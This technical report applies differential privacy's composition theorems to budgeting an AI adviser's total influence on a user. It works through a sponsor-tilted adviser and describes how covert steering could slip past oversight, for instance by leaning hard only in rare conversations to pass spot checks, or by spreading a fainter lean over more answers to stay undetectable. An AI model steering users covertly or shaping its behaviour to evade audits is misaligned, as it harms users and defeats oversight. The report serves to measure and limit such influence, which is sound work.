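# Using differential privacy's composition theorems to budget an AI adviser's total influence

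## Differential privacy and the idea of limiting influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can change what a program publishes from people's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith presented the first modern version in March 2006, and Dwork gave it its present name a few months later. Much of its appeal is that limits on separate publications can be combined. If each of a hundred tables respects a limit, a rule called a composition theorem gives a limit for all hundred together, so an agency can fix a total in advance and divide it among the tables. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, describes this total as a "privacy-loss budget" that policymakers can allocate.

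A total is needed because facts that are harmless alone can be revealing together. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that pays for health benefits and can see how many employees are currently receiving prenatal care. One count doesn't identify anyone, but if the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can infer that she is probably receiving prenatal care.

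An AI assistant that gives advice poses a similar problem. Suppose it answers a few questions a day for one person, and each answer leans very slightly toward an end the person did not ask for, such as a sponsor's product or an opinion that training favoured. This report calls that lean an agenda. Its effect in any single answer is small, but the combined effect over a year might matter. The question is whether composition theorems could cap the year's total, giving the user a fixed influence budget that every answer draws on.

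Testing an AI adviser's answers one at a time does not show how much it influences a user in total. Most work on manipulative chatbots looks for manipulation within a session, and Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about content filters, which may approve many replies and still miss that a chatbot repeatedly endorses a user's beliefs or later uses something the user confided. In the experiments in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants in every group found the chatbot more competent and useful from one session to the next, felt closer to it, and volunteered more about themselves. The study does not show that closeness caused the disclosure, but it makes it plausible that the same answer influences a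 user more later in the relationship than at the start.

The best numbers on steering come from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one book each from a real catalogue, in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly marked as sponsored. Of the participants who used a search page that moved sponsored titles up, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. Of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, 61.2% did. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its purpose, the share fell to 40.7%, and participants identified the promoted books with an average accuracy of only 9.5%, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Users do have some defences against blatant steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an earlier finding that most of 23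 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a soft nudge from their operator. In its own tests on ten open-source models, the best counter-prompt a user could type cut such recommendations by a factor of 47. But a user facing a lean of two or three percentage points would have no obvious reason to type the prompt.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose a survey asks ten people whether they have a genetic disease. Each person types yes or no into a machine, which flips each answer independently with probability 1/4 and then prints it beside the person's name. A printed answer is therefore correct three times in four. S. L. Warner introduced this method, called randomised response, in 1965. It makes each answer less reliable but still lets researchers estimate the share of people who have the disease. If a large survey prints 35% yes, the true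 share is about 20%, because 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.35.

One of the ten is Ada. Consider two versions of the survey in which the other nine people type the same things, while Ada types yes in one version and no in the other. Two inputs that differ in a single record like this are neighbouring inputs. Write M for the machine, x and x′ for the neighbouring inputs, and y for a list the machine might print. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs and every possible y,

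Pr(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) = y).

In the survey, the other nine people contribute the same factors to both sides, and these cancel, leaving only Ada's printed answer. That answer has probability 0.75 under one input and 0.25 under the other. The ratio is 3, so epsilon (ε) is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. At ε = 0, the list would not depend on anyone's entry and would be useless. At ε = 1, the probability of any list can change by up to a factor of about 2.7. The inequality must also hold with x and x′ swapped, so it limits falls in probability as well as rises.

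Epsilon is the upper limit on an output's privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the output's probability under x divided by its probability under x′. If Ada typed yes, the list shows yes beside her name with probability 0.75, and the loss from comparing "she typed yes" with "she typed no" is then +1.10. Otherwise the list shows no, the loss is −1.10, and the list is evidence for the wrong conclusion. Her average loss is 0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10, or about 0.55, which is half of epsilon. The average can be much further below epsilon than this.

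Sometimes a strict ceiling is too much to ask. Imagine that once in a million runs the machine jams and prints the raw entries under a heading that admits it. A raw list with yes beside Ada's name is possible under one input and impossible under the other, the ratio is infinite, and no ε will do. The usual remedy is a second number, delta (δ), and a weaker requirement for every set S of outputs:

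Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(x′) ∈ S) + δ.

The faulty machine meets this with ε = 1.10 and δ = 0.000001. Delta is in effect a failure probability, and Steinke advises keeping it at one in a million or less, while ε can be around 1.

The last term is post-processing. Suppose an insurer obtains the list, merges it with other files and decides whom to refuse. Nothing it does can loosen the limit, provided Ada's entry reaches it only through the list. If the insurer would have refused her 2% of the time had she typed no, it will refuse her at most 6% of the time if she typed yes. We can be sure of this without knowing how the insurer makes its decisions. That matters even more for advice, because a person's mind does the processing.

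### A limit on causes

Researchers have disagreed about what this guarantee assumes. Suppose Byron, another of the ten, is Ada's son. Her genes affect his, so a yes beside his name is evidence about her. If he has the disease exactly when she does, her condition can change the probability of a list by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, while what she types can change it only by a factor of 3. Some concluded that differential privacy assumes that people are unrelated, or that the snooper already knows every record but one. Others denied that it assumes either.

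Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2019), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, trace the dispute to a confusion of correlation with causation. Seeing Byron's answer changes what one should believe about Ada, and differential privacy does not prevent that. But if an experimenter sets Ada's entry to yes or no without changing anyone else's, the probability of any given printed list changes by at most a factor of e^ε, however closely the people are related. Tschantz and colleagues prove, without assuming that people are independent, that the original definition is equivalent to requiring this causal limit for every population.

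When the guarantee is read as a claim about interventions, epsilon bounds the logarithm of a risk ratio, the figure medical statisticians use to express how much a treatment changes the chance of an outcome. If 6% of treated patients and 3% of untreated ones fall ill in a trial, the risk ratio is 2. Tschantz and colleagues define a general version, called bounded relative probability, for any two variables X and Y. It requires that setting X to one value rather than another changes the probability of any value of Y by a factor of at most e^ε. Differential privacy is the case where X is a record and Y is the published output. They suggest that this is why researchers found uses for differential privacy in fairness, in keeping statistical results valid and in defending machine-learning systems from attack. In each case the aim was to limit the size of an effect.

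Influence is also an effect, so the definition by Tschantz and colleagues can be applied to an assistant's agenda instead of a person's record, though they do not discuss advice. Suppose that having an agenda changes the probability of every possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε. The same limit then applies to what the user does with the answer, because of the post-processing property, and nobody has to model the user's psychology. By the composition theorems, the values of ε add up over successive answers, even when a later answer depends on an earlier one.

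Tschantz and colleagues warn that bounding relative probability does not guarantee privacy by itself, because the guarantee depends on which variables one chooses to bound. The same is true of influence. Users ask for advice in order to be influenced by it, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* notes that people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. Capping every effect of an answer would therefore limit the help as well as the harm, so the baseline the advice is compared with has to separate the two. The limit also covers only influence through the adviser's answers. A sponsor that reaches the same user with billboards has a second path, just as Ada's genes had one through Byron.

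Another difference is that the party flipping the answers in the survey wants the guarantee to hold, while an adviser with an agenda may not. Someone other than the adviser therefore has to impose the limit and check it.

### A running example

An assistant recommends a product to one user on 1,000 occasions a year, a little under three a day. On each occasion two products suit the user equally well, and one of them belongs to a sponsor. An even-handed adviser names the sponsor's product with probability 0.5. A tilted adviser names it with probability 0.525. The two word their recommendations identically, so the name is all that can differ. (If the tilted adviser also praised the sponsor's product more warmly, the comparison would have to cover the praise.)

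| Product named | Even-handed adviser | Tilted adviser | Logarithm of tilted over even-handed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's | 0.5 | 0.525 | +0.0488 |
| The rival's | 0.5 | 0.475 | −0.0513 |

The larger of the two in absolute value is ln(0.5/0.475), about 0.0513, which is the epsilon for one answer. It arises when the tilted adviser names the rival. If the user would buy the sponsor's product half the time on even-handed advice, the tilt can reduce her chance of not buying it from 0.5 to no less than 0.5/1.0526 = 0.475. Her chance of buying it on that occasion therefore rises to at most 52.5%, whether she follows recommendations blindly or argues with them.

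In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot, compared with 26.8% with a version that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is about 0.83, sixteen times the figure for the tilted adviser. Since post-processing can't increase a ratio, the gap between the two chatbots' conversations must have been at least that large, sampling error aside.

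One answer provides almost no evidence of the adviser's tilt. Someone who sees a single recommendation and must guess which of two equally likely advisers made it can be right at most 51.25% of the time. With all 1,000 answers, the best guess is right about 79% of the time. On average, the tilted adviser recommends the sponsor's product 525 times in the year, 25 more than the even-handed one. The average log-ratio per answer is only about 0.00125, roughly one-fortieth of the ceiling, so the total grows much more slowly when one adds up the averages instead of the ceilings.

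The example requires both advisers to choose their answers partly at random. If one always named the sponsor's product and the other always named the rival's, the ratio would be infinite from the first answer.

### Parts that already exist

Searches of recent preprints and one general web search, up to October 2026, turned up several parts of an influence budget built on composition theorems, but no complete one. Searches this limited can easily miss work, especially work that uses different terms for the same idea.

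The closest work is Oberman's (2026) *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which models an AI that can only give advice. Unlike the ε above, Oberman's ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that currently follows the advice, and the advice itself can raise it. He proves that a limit verified only at deployment does not bound how much control the person eventually loses. A cap that holds throughout the conversation, whatever happens in it, does bound the loss of what the person can still secure by their own choices, but it does not undo earlier steering. The main text does not use differential privacy.

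*Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps a running total to stop a language model from reproducing copyrighted text. It sets a budget for the log-ratio between that model and a safe reference model, then spends it token by token. The budget covers one piece of text, so a year of advice would need another budget covering all of it.

The third part, the idea of comparing decisions, comes from work on social media. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (2020) proposes a test called decision robustness, which requires a user's decisions to be indistinguishable whichever of two feeds the user saw. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) develops a statistical test that compares a platform's filtered feed with a reference feed and that an auditor can repeat over time. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) bases a regulatory scheme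 on a similar comparison with a baseline feed. Social media auditors usually cannot see what users go on to decide, so they have to infer the influence from the feeds. Auditors of an AI adviser will often be unable to see users' decisions either.

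## How small losses add up over many answers

Each of the tilted adviser's answers has an epsilon of about 0.0513. Composition theorems use that figure to limit the total epsilon of the adviser's history, which is the 1,000 answers it gives in a year. Different theorems give limits ranging from 51.3 down to about 8.5, all of them valid. The smaller limits come from analyzing a typical year more closely, and all but the largest allow a small delta.

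### Adding the ceilings

Basic composition follows from multiplying probabilities. If the adviser chooses its answers independently, the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its answers. The ratio between the two advisers is therefore a product too. Write r₁ for the ratio on the first answer, r₂ for the ratio on the second, and so on up to rₖ. Each ratio is at most e raised to that answer's epsilon, so

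r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ ≤ e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) × … × e^(εₖ) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ).

The same argument with the two advisers swapped limits how far the ratio can fall. The epsilons add, and delta stays at zero. In the running example, the total epsilon is 1,000 × 0.0513, or about 51.3.

That total is correct but nearly useless, since e^51.3 is about 2 × 10²². An outcome with one chance in a billion under even-handed advice could become certain without exceeding the limit.

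Steinke shows by example that a better proof can't lower the basic total. A program publishes k counts and adds Laplace noise to each. This noise is a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its density falls by a fixed factor with each unit of distance from zero. Here that factor is e^(ε/k), so each count has a limit of ε/k and the basic total is ε. Suppose one person's record raises every count by one, and every published value lies above both possible true counts. Each value is then one unit closer to the larger count, so it is e^(ε/k) times as likely with the record as without it. Multiplying the k factors gives a ratio of e^ε, the largest that a total of ε allows.

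But to produce that list, the noise must be positive all k times, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. That is about one in a thousand for ten counts and one in 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 counts.

In the advice example, the ratio reaches e^51.3 only if the adviser names the rival's product 1,000 times in a row, which an even-handed adviser does with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The basic total therefore covers a year that will almost certainly never happen. Someone willing to ignore events rarer than one in a million can use a much smaller total.

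### Small steps that mostly cancel

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved the first advanced composition theorem in 2010. Steinke's version of the proof begins by taking logarithms, which turn the product of ratios into a sum, so the privacy loss of a history is the sum of the losses of its answers. Basic composition adds up the largest loss each answer could have, but most of the actual losses cancel, so the tilted adviser's average loss is only about 0.00125.

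If an answer respects a small ε, its average loss must be smaller than ε. The average could equal ε only if every possible answer were e^ε times likelier under one adviser than under the other. That is impossible because each adviser's probabilities add up to 1, so if some answers are likelier under one adviser, others must be less likely.

Steinke makes this precise using two facts about the loss Z of a single answer: it lies between −ε and +ε, and the average of e^(−Z) under the tilted adviser is 1. (The average multiplies each of the tilted adviser's probabilities by the ratio of even-handed to tilted. This gives the even-handed probabilities, which sum to 1.) Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, then shows that the average loss is at most ε²/2. For the running example that is 0.00132, just above the true 0.00125. The standard deviation of the loss is at most ε, since the loss is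 never more than ε from zero.

Over 1,000 independent answers, the average losses add up to at most 1.32. The variances also add, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of answers, to at most √1,000 × 0.0513, or 1.62. The year's total loss therefore roughly follows a bell curve centred near 1.3 with a standard deviation near 1.6. The basic total of 51.3 is about 31 standard deviations from the centre.

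The bell curve is only an approximation, and its guaranteed accuracy isn't good enough here. The central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation, allows an error of around 1/√k. For 1,000 answers that is about 0.03, some thirty thousand times larger than a delta of one in a million. Steinke therefore works with the average of e^(tZ) for a positive number t, which gives heavy weight to large losses. For one answer this average is at most e^(t(t+1)ε²/2). For independent answers the averages multiply, so for k answers it is at most e^(kt(t+1)ε²/2). A positive quantity can exceed c times its average at most 1/c of the time. Apply that rule, pick the best t, and set the resulting probability equal to δ. The total is then

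ε(total) = ½kε² + ε × √(2k ln(1/δ)).

The probability that a history's loss exceeds this total is at most δ. If δ is one in a million, √(2 ln(1/δ)) is about 5.26, so the formula gives the average loss plus 5.26 standard deviations, or 1.32 + 5.26 × 1.62, which is about 9.8.

The 2010 theorem gives a slightly larger number. As restated in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), it reads

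ε(total) = ε × √(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The square-root term is the same, at about 8.53. The other term is 2.70 instead of 1.32, because the older proof used a looser limit on the average loss. The total is about 11.2.

Basic composition is still the better choice for short conversations. The basic total grows in proportion to k and the advanced total mostly in proportion to √k, so they cross at about k = 2 ln(1/δ). With δ at one in a million, that is 27.6, so the basic total is tighter below roughly 28 answers. With the small average term included, the basic total stays tighter through the 29th answer under Steinke's formula and through the 30th under the 2010 formula. At three answers a day, the totals cross after about ten days. An accountant never has to choose between them, because Steinke also proves a version that uses whichever total is smaller.

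The theorem also covers answers that have a delta of their own. In the 2010 version, the total delta is kδ + δ′, where δ is the allowance for each answer and δ′ is the extra allowance for the composition. A per-answer delta of one in a million adds up to 0.001 over 1,000 answers. To keep the year's total near one in a million, each answer's delta can be only about one in a billion.

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, points out that the allowance δ covers two very different kinds of failure, which can have the same (ε, δ). In one, the limit gives way gradually, so that on rare occasions the ratio is somewhat larger than it should be. In the other, the secret is fully revealed with probability δ. For an adviser, the first would be an occasional lean toward the sponsor that is a little stronger than the rules permit, and the second would be the sponsor writing one answer in a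 million outright.

### Rényi divergence

Mironov also objects that losses stated as epsilon and delta are hard to add up. By Steinke's formula, an adviser that gives 1,000 answers at ε = 0.0513 each satisfies ε = 7.3 with δ = 0.001, ε = 9.8 with δ = 0.000001, and ε = 11.8 with δ = 0.000000001, all at once. To combine this year with next year, an accountant has to pick one of these pairs for each year, and different picks give different results. The number of possible combinations grows with each added year. Mironov proposes recording a quantity that can simply be added, then converting the sum to epsilon and delta once, at the end.

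What he records is the Rényi divergence, which the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For two probability distributions P and Q and a number α greater than 1, called the order, it is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) × ln( average over Q of (P/Q)^α ).

Raising the ratio to a power gives extra weight to the outcomes where P and Q differ most, and this weight grows with the order α. The divergence becomes the average privacy loss as α falls to 1, and the largest possible loss, which is the ordinary epsilon, as α goes to infinity. For one answer, the divergence of the tilted adviser from the even-handed one is 0.00125 at order 1, 0.0025 at order 2 and 0.012 at order 10, and it approaches 0.0488 as the order goes to infinity. The divergence in the other direction is 0.0513 at infinite order, and a limit has to cover both directions.

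At order 2, the average inside the logarithm for one answer is ½ × (1.05² + 0.95²), or 1.0025. For two independent answers, the average runs over all four combinations and factors into 1.0025 × 1.0025. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so two answers have exactly twice the divergence of one. At every order, 1,000 such answers have 1,000 times the divergence of one, and the calculation needs no delta.

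Mironov's conversion goes as follows. If the divergence of order α is at most r in both directions, then for any δ between 0 and 1 the history satisfies

ε = r + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), with that δ.

The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any set S of histories: P(S) ≤ (e^r × Q(S))^((α − 1)/α). When e^r × Q(S) is not too small, raising it to that power increases it by at most a factor of δ^(−1/(α−1)), which gives the extra term in the formula. When e^r × Q(S) is very small, the inequality shows that P(S) is at most δ, so the allowance covers this case.

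The accountant can choose the order α. A higher order makes r larger but the extra term smaller. For an answer with limit ε, the divergence of order α is at most ½αε², so for 1,000 answers in the running example, r is at most about 1.32α.

| Order α | Divergence over 1,000 answers | Added by the conversion | Total ε at δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.97 | 27.63 | 29.60 |
| 2 | 2.63 | 13.82 | 16.45 |
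| 4 | 5.26 | 4.61 | 9.87 |
| 4.24 | 5.58 | 4.26 | 9.84 |
| 5 | 6.58 | 3.45 | 10.03 |
| 16 | 21.05 | 0.92 | 21.97 |

The Rényi order that gives the smallest total is 1 + √(ln(1/δ) / (½kε²)), here about 4.24, and that total is about 9.8. This matches Steinke's formula because the average of e^(tZ) in his proof is the Rényi average of order t + 1, so the two methods do the same calculation.

The constant ½ makes the total much smaller. Mironov's short proof gives a divergence limit of 2αε², which would put the total at about 22.3. He credits the ½ to a longer argument by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke.

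The best order can't be known in advance, because it depends on how many answers there will be. Mironov suggests tracking a short list of orders side by side. He tested 13 orders, from 1.5 to 64 plus infinity, on a mixture of three mechanisms, and the resulting limits were nearly identical to those from the best possible order. In the running example, restricting the choice to his list means using order 4, which loosens the limit by about 0.03.

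The method also handles answers with different limits. Suppose 900 of the year's answers have a limit of 0.0513 and the other 100, on a topic where the adviser has more latitude, have a limit of 0.2. The divergences add up to about 3.18α. The best order gives a total of about 16.4, compared with 66.2 under basic composition.

### How much slack remains

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), by Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath, improved on earlier bounds for answers that all share one limit. It gives the exact region of epsilon and delta that k such answers can reach, so no general rule for them can be tighter.

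Steinke proves that anything satisfying an epsilon limit can be imitated by running randomised response, the coin-flipping survey method, at the same epsilon and then processing its output. Since processing can't increase the loss, 1,000 randomised-response answers are as bad as any 1,000 answers under the same limit, and their total loss can be found by counting coin flips. With a limit of 0.0513 per answer, the exact total is roughly 8.5, using a bell-curve approximation to the count.

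If the two advisers are known exactly, the theorem isn't needed, because the loss depends only on how many times the history contains the sponsor's name. The formula for bell curves in Wang's slides, *Lecture 8 Privacy Accounting (Part II) and a demo of autodp*, gives about 8.3 for a year. The year's loss exceeds 8.3 when the adviser names the sponsor's product at least 596 times, which the tilted adviser does in a few years out of a million.

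| Method | Total ε for 1,000 answers | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 51.3 | 0 |
| Advanced composition, 2010 formula | 11.2 | 0.000001 |
| Rényi divergence, or Steinke's formula | 9.8 | 0.000001 |
| Rényi divergence with a refined conversion | 9.1 | 0.000001 |
| Optimal composition | about 8.5 | 0.000001 |
| Direct calculation for these two advisers | about 8.3 | 0.000001 |

The refined conversion comes from *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy* (2019), which subtracts a small correction from Mironov's formula. Researchers still use both formulas. *Private Generative Bootstrap via Blocking* (2026) adds up the Rényi privacy losses from each step and converts the total with Mironov's formula, but calls the resulting bound "transparent but not tight enough" and also gives a tighter one. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026),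 a draft, contains computer-checked proofs of Mironov's conversion and two later ones.

*The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (Jack Murtagh and Salil Vadhan, 2015) shows that finding the exact total is #P-hard when the limits differ from answer to answer. This means that there is probably no efficient exact method, but the paper also gives an efficient approximation. The approximation would be good enough for an influence budget. The gap between 8.3 and 9.8 is much smaller than the gap between either of them and 51.3.

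### When each question depends on the last answer

The derivations so far assume that the answers are independent, but in a conversation each answer can depend on earlier ones. A user told about the sponsor's headphones may ask about their warranty, while one told about the rival's may ask for something cheaper. The adviser also remembers what the user said last week. The theorems would be of little use for advice if they covered only independent answers.

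The composition theorems also cover questions that depend on earlier answers, under the name adaptive composition. *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* defines it as a game. Someone sets a hidden switch to 0 or 1 and leaves it there. In each round, an opponent who has seen every earlier output picks two neighbouring inputs and a mechanism, then receives the mechanism's output for whichever input the switch selects. The theorems limit how much the opponent can learn about the switch from all the outputs together, however cleverly it chooses. For an AI adviser, the switch represents whether the adviser has an agenda, and the opponent could be the user or anyone else who shapes the questions.

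Mironov's proof for two answers shows why the limits still add when the second answer depends on the first. The probability of a two-answer history is the probability of the first answer multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. With the first answer fixed, the average over the second is at most e^((α−1)r₂), where r₂ is the second answer's divergence limit. Because this bound is the same for every first answer, it can be factored out of the remaining average, which is over the first answer alone and is at most e^((α−1)r₁). Multiplying the two bounds gives a total limit of r₁ + r₂, as before. Steinke notes that the losses in an adaptive conversation are no longer independent, but it is enough for each one to stay within its limit whatever the earlier answers were.

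Adaptivity doesn't make the limits worse either. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that the best possible total for mechanisms fixed in advance is also the best possible total when the opponent chooses them along the way. All the figures in the table above hold for a real conversation, provided the schedule of limits is fixed beforehand. (Changing the limits during the conversation takes a further theorem.)

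The proof does require each answer to stay within its limit after every possible history, with both advisers facing the same history. A limit that holds on average over conversations isn't enough. For example, an adviser might keep within 0.0513 in ordinary conversations but name the sponsor's product 90% of the time once a user mentions being in a hurry. The epsilon for a hurried answer is ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61, which by the basic sum is as much as 31 ordinary answers. If one conversation in a hundred is hurried, the average epsilon over all conversations is still only about 0.067, and the adviser could easily pass a spot check.

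The adviser may lean differently with different users or on different days, and may use everything it remembers to decide when. The theorems still hold as long as no single answer exceeds its limit.

### Telling two advisers apart, and counting the decisions they move

A total epsilon limits how well anyone could tell, from the complete history, which of two advisers produced it. Wang's slides state this as an equivalent limit on a test's two error rates. Suppose an auditor uses a test to classify an adviser as tilted or even-handed from a year of its answers. If the test wrongly flags even-handed advisers with probability a, it correctly flags tilted ones with probability at most e^ε × a + δ. With a total epsilon of 9.8, e^ε is about 18,800, so a test that wrongly flags one even-handed adviser in 100,000 could catch at most 19% of tilted ones.

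Because post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee, the "test" can be anything that results from the advice, such as the user changing banks. An outcome that occurs once in 100,000 years of even-handed advice would occur in at most 19% of years of tilted advice. For more common outcomes, such as one that occurs in 1% of years of even-handed advice, this pair of numbers gives no protection, since 18,800 × 1% is far more than 1.

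The Rényi inequality gives a tighter bound here, because an accountant can choose the order to suit the outcome. It limits an outcome with a 1% chance under even-handed advice to at most about 37%. The bell-curve calculation puts the true worst case for these two advisers at about 23%. Mironov calls such guarantees baseline-dependent because they are weaker for rarer events. In his example, a process with a divergence of 0.1 at order 10 can move the probability of a 50% event to between 41.9% and 58.6%, but it can more than double the probability of a one-in-a-thousand event.

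Wang's slides also reproduce a rough scale that measures privacy by how many standard deviations separate two bell curves. A separation of 0.5 is "reasonably private", 1 is "borderline private" and 3 is "basically non-private". For the two advisers, the separation is 0.5 after 100 answers, 1.58 after 1,000 and 3 after 3,600, or about three and a half years.

None of these figures measures how many of the user's decisions the lean has changed. The lean adds an average of 25 sponsored recommendations a year. The even-handed adviser's count varies by chance from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 16. The separation of 1.58 is 25 divided by this standard deviation. The extra recommendations grow in proportion to the number of answers, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Advanced composition takes this chance variation into account, so its total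 rises more slowly than the number of extra recommendations.

An adviser can exploit that difference by leaning less in each answer and giving more answers. The following calculation holds fixed how hard the two advisers are to tell apart.

| Answers | Sponsor's product named | Advanced total (δ = 0.000001) | Basic total | Extra sponsored recommendations | Chance scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
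| 1,000 | 52.5% | 9.8 | 51.3 | 25 | 16 |
| 4,000 | 51.25% | 9.7 | 101.3 | 50 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 50.25% | 9.6 | 501.3 | 250 | 158 |

An institution whose staff ask about 270 questions a day would reach the last row in a year. By the advanced total, its adviser is no worse than the one in the first row, and an auditor with the full record would be right about 79% of the time in either case. But the adviser in the last row has made ten times as many extra recommendations for the sponsor. If each led to a purchase, the sponsor would gain 250 sales instead of 25.

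Steinke proves that if two positive quantities satisfy an epsilon limit with δ at zero, the average of one is at most e^ε times the average of the other. When this lemma is applied to each occasion separately, the chance of naming the sponsor's product can rise from 0.5 to at most 0.5 × 1.0526, or 0.5263. Over 1,000 occasions, that allows an average of at most about 26 extra recommendations, and the true figure is 25. When the limit on each occasion is small, this ceiling is close to half the basic total, so the basic total grows roughly in proportion to the extra recommendations. Applying the lemma to the year's whole count, with the basic total as epsilon, gives a useless limit far above the 1,000 recommendations possible.

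An influence budget probably needs both totals. The advanced or Rényi total is the right one for limiting how much likelier the advice could make a rare and serious outcome, or for keeping its agenda too faint to show up in the record. The basic sum is far too high for those purposes, but it is the better measure of how many ordinary choices went the sponsor's way, and replacing it with the smaller total would hide most of that effect.

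Even the basic sum counts decisions correctly only when each choice depends on that occasion's answer alone. Someone who buys the sponsor's printer will need the sponsor's ink for years, even if no later answer favors the sponsor. Total epsilon still limits how much more likely any such chain of events can become, but one changed decision can lead to a hundred others that the count of 26 would miss.

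## Choosing what the AI's advice is compared with

An epsilon measures the difference between two situations, and someone has to choose them. In the survey the choice was easy, since Ada types either yes or no. For an AI adviser, an auditor could compare what users do after getting its advice with what they would do with no advice, with advice from another adviser they already trust, or with advice from a copy of the AI that has a different agenda. The same adviser gets very different totals under these comparisons. When the comparison is with no advice, good advice adds as much to the total as manipulation does.

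One example can illustrate all the comparisons. Maya's boiler has failed, and she must repair or replace it. Repair is the right choice for her. She would choose it with probability 0.5 without advice and 0.9 after the AI's answer.

### Advice against no advice

Here epsilon is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that Maya makes a given decision after reading the answer and the probability that she makes the same decision without it. The ratio has to use the probabilities of her decision rather than of the answer, because an AI that is switched off has zero probability of giving any answer, which would make the ratio infinite even if nobody read the answer.

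This comparison counts anything in the advice that changes what Maya does, including a sponsor's bias, honest mistakes, flattery and overconfidence. It also doesn't require anyone to vouch for another adviser as a baseline. For a few decisions, such as how to vote, a person might reasonably want to cap all outside influence, whether or not it improves the choice.

For most advice, though, the budget would run out too quickly to be practical. Maya's chance of choosing correctly rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8, whose logarithm is about 0.59. Her chance of choosing wrongly falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a factor of 5. Epsilon limits both changes, so this one answer requires an epsilon of ln 5, or about 1.61. The tilted adviser's basic total for a year was 51.3, and about 32 answers as good as Maya's would use that up. An adviser held to 0.0513 per answer could at best reduce her chance of a mistake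 from 50% to 47.5%.

Bad advice that raised the probability of the wrong choice to 0.9 would have the same epsilon, 1.61. Raising the probability of a correct choice from 0.9 to 0.99 prevents nine mistakes in a hundred, compared with forty for Maya's answer, but has a larger epsilon of ln 10, or 2.30. An answer that removed all doubt would have an infinite epsilon.

Privacy researchers faced this problem first. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), Dwork proved that one natural version of this goal is impossible. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor showed that it is unachievable whenever the database is useful, because a snooper may hold other information that reveals something about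 a person when combined with the database.

*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) gives the standard example of a smoker, Rick, who joins a medical study in the early 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. The finding would have hurt Rick just as much if he had stayed out of the study. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) points out that a rule limiting how far published data may change anyone's beliefs would require statisticians to suppress the finding. Dwork's solution, differential privacy, instead compares a study that includes Rick's record with one that doesn't, so the public can still learn the finding while Rick's own contribution stays small.

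An influence budget needs a similar change. Maya's improved decision corresponds to the finding about smoking, and the budget should leave it alone.

### The AI against a reference adviser

A reference adviser is another source of answers, such as an earlier system that people trust. Epsilon now limits the logarithm of the ratio between the AI's probability of giving a particular answer and the reference adviser's probability of giving that answer to the same question after the same conversation. The limit applies to the answer, and by the post-processing property it also applies to whatever Maya decides.

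Good advice doesn't count against the influence budget to the extent that the reference adviser would also have given it. Suppose Maya would make the right choice 80% of the time with the reference adviser, and the AI cuts her chance of a mistake from 0.2 to 0.1. The AI's epsilon is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Measured against no advice, it would be at least 1.61.

The most developed version of this comparison comes from work on copyright. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to a given copyrighted work. One of its default measures works like epsilon but uses base-2 logarithms, so under a limit of k bits, no event can be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model.

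One bit equals an epsilon of about 0.69. Vyas and colleagues can allow several bits because a model that has never seen a novel will reproduce a page of it only by chance, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the page gets longer. Even multiplied by a thousand, that probability is close to zero. Budgets that work for copyright would be far too large for advice, because an even-handed adviser already names the sponsor's product half the time, and a single bit is enough to raise that to 100%.

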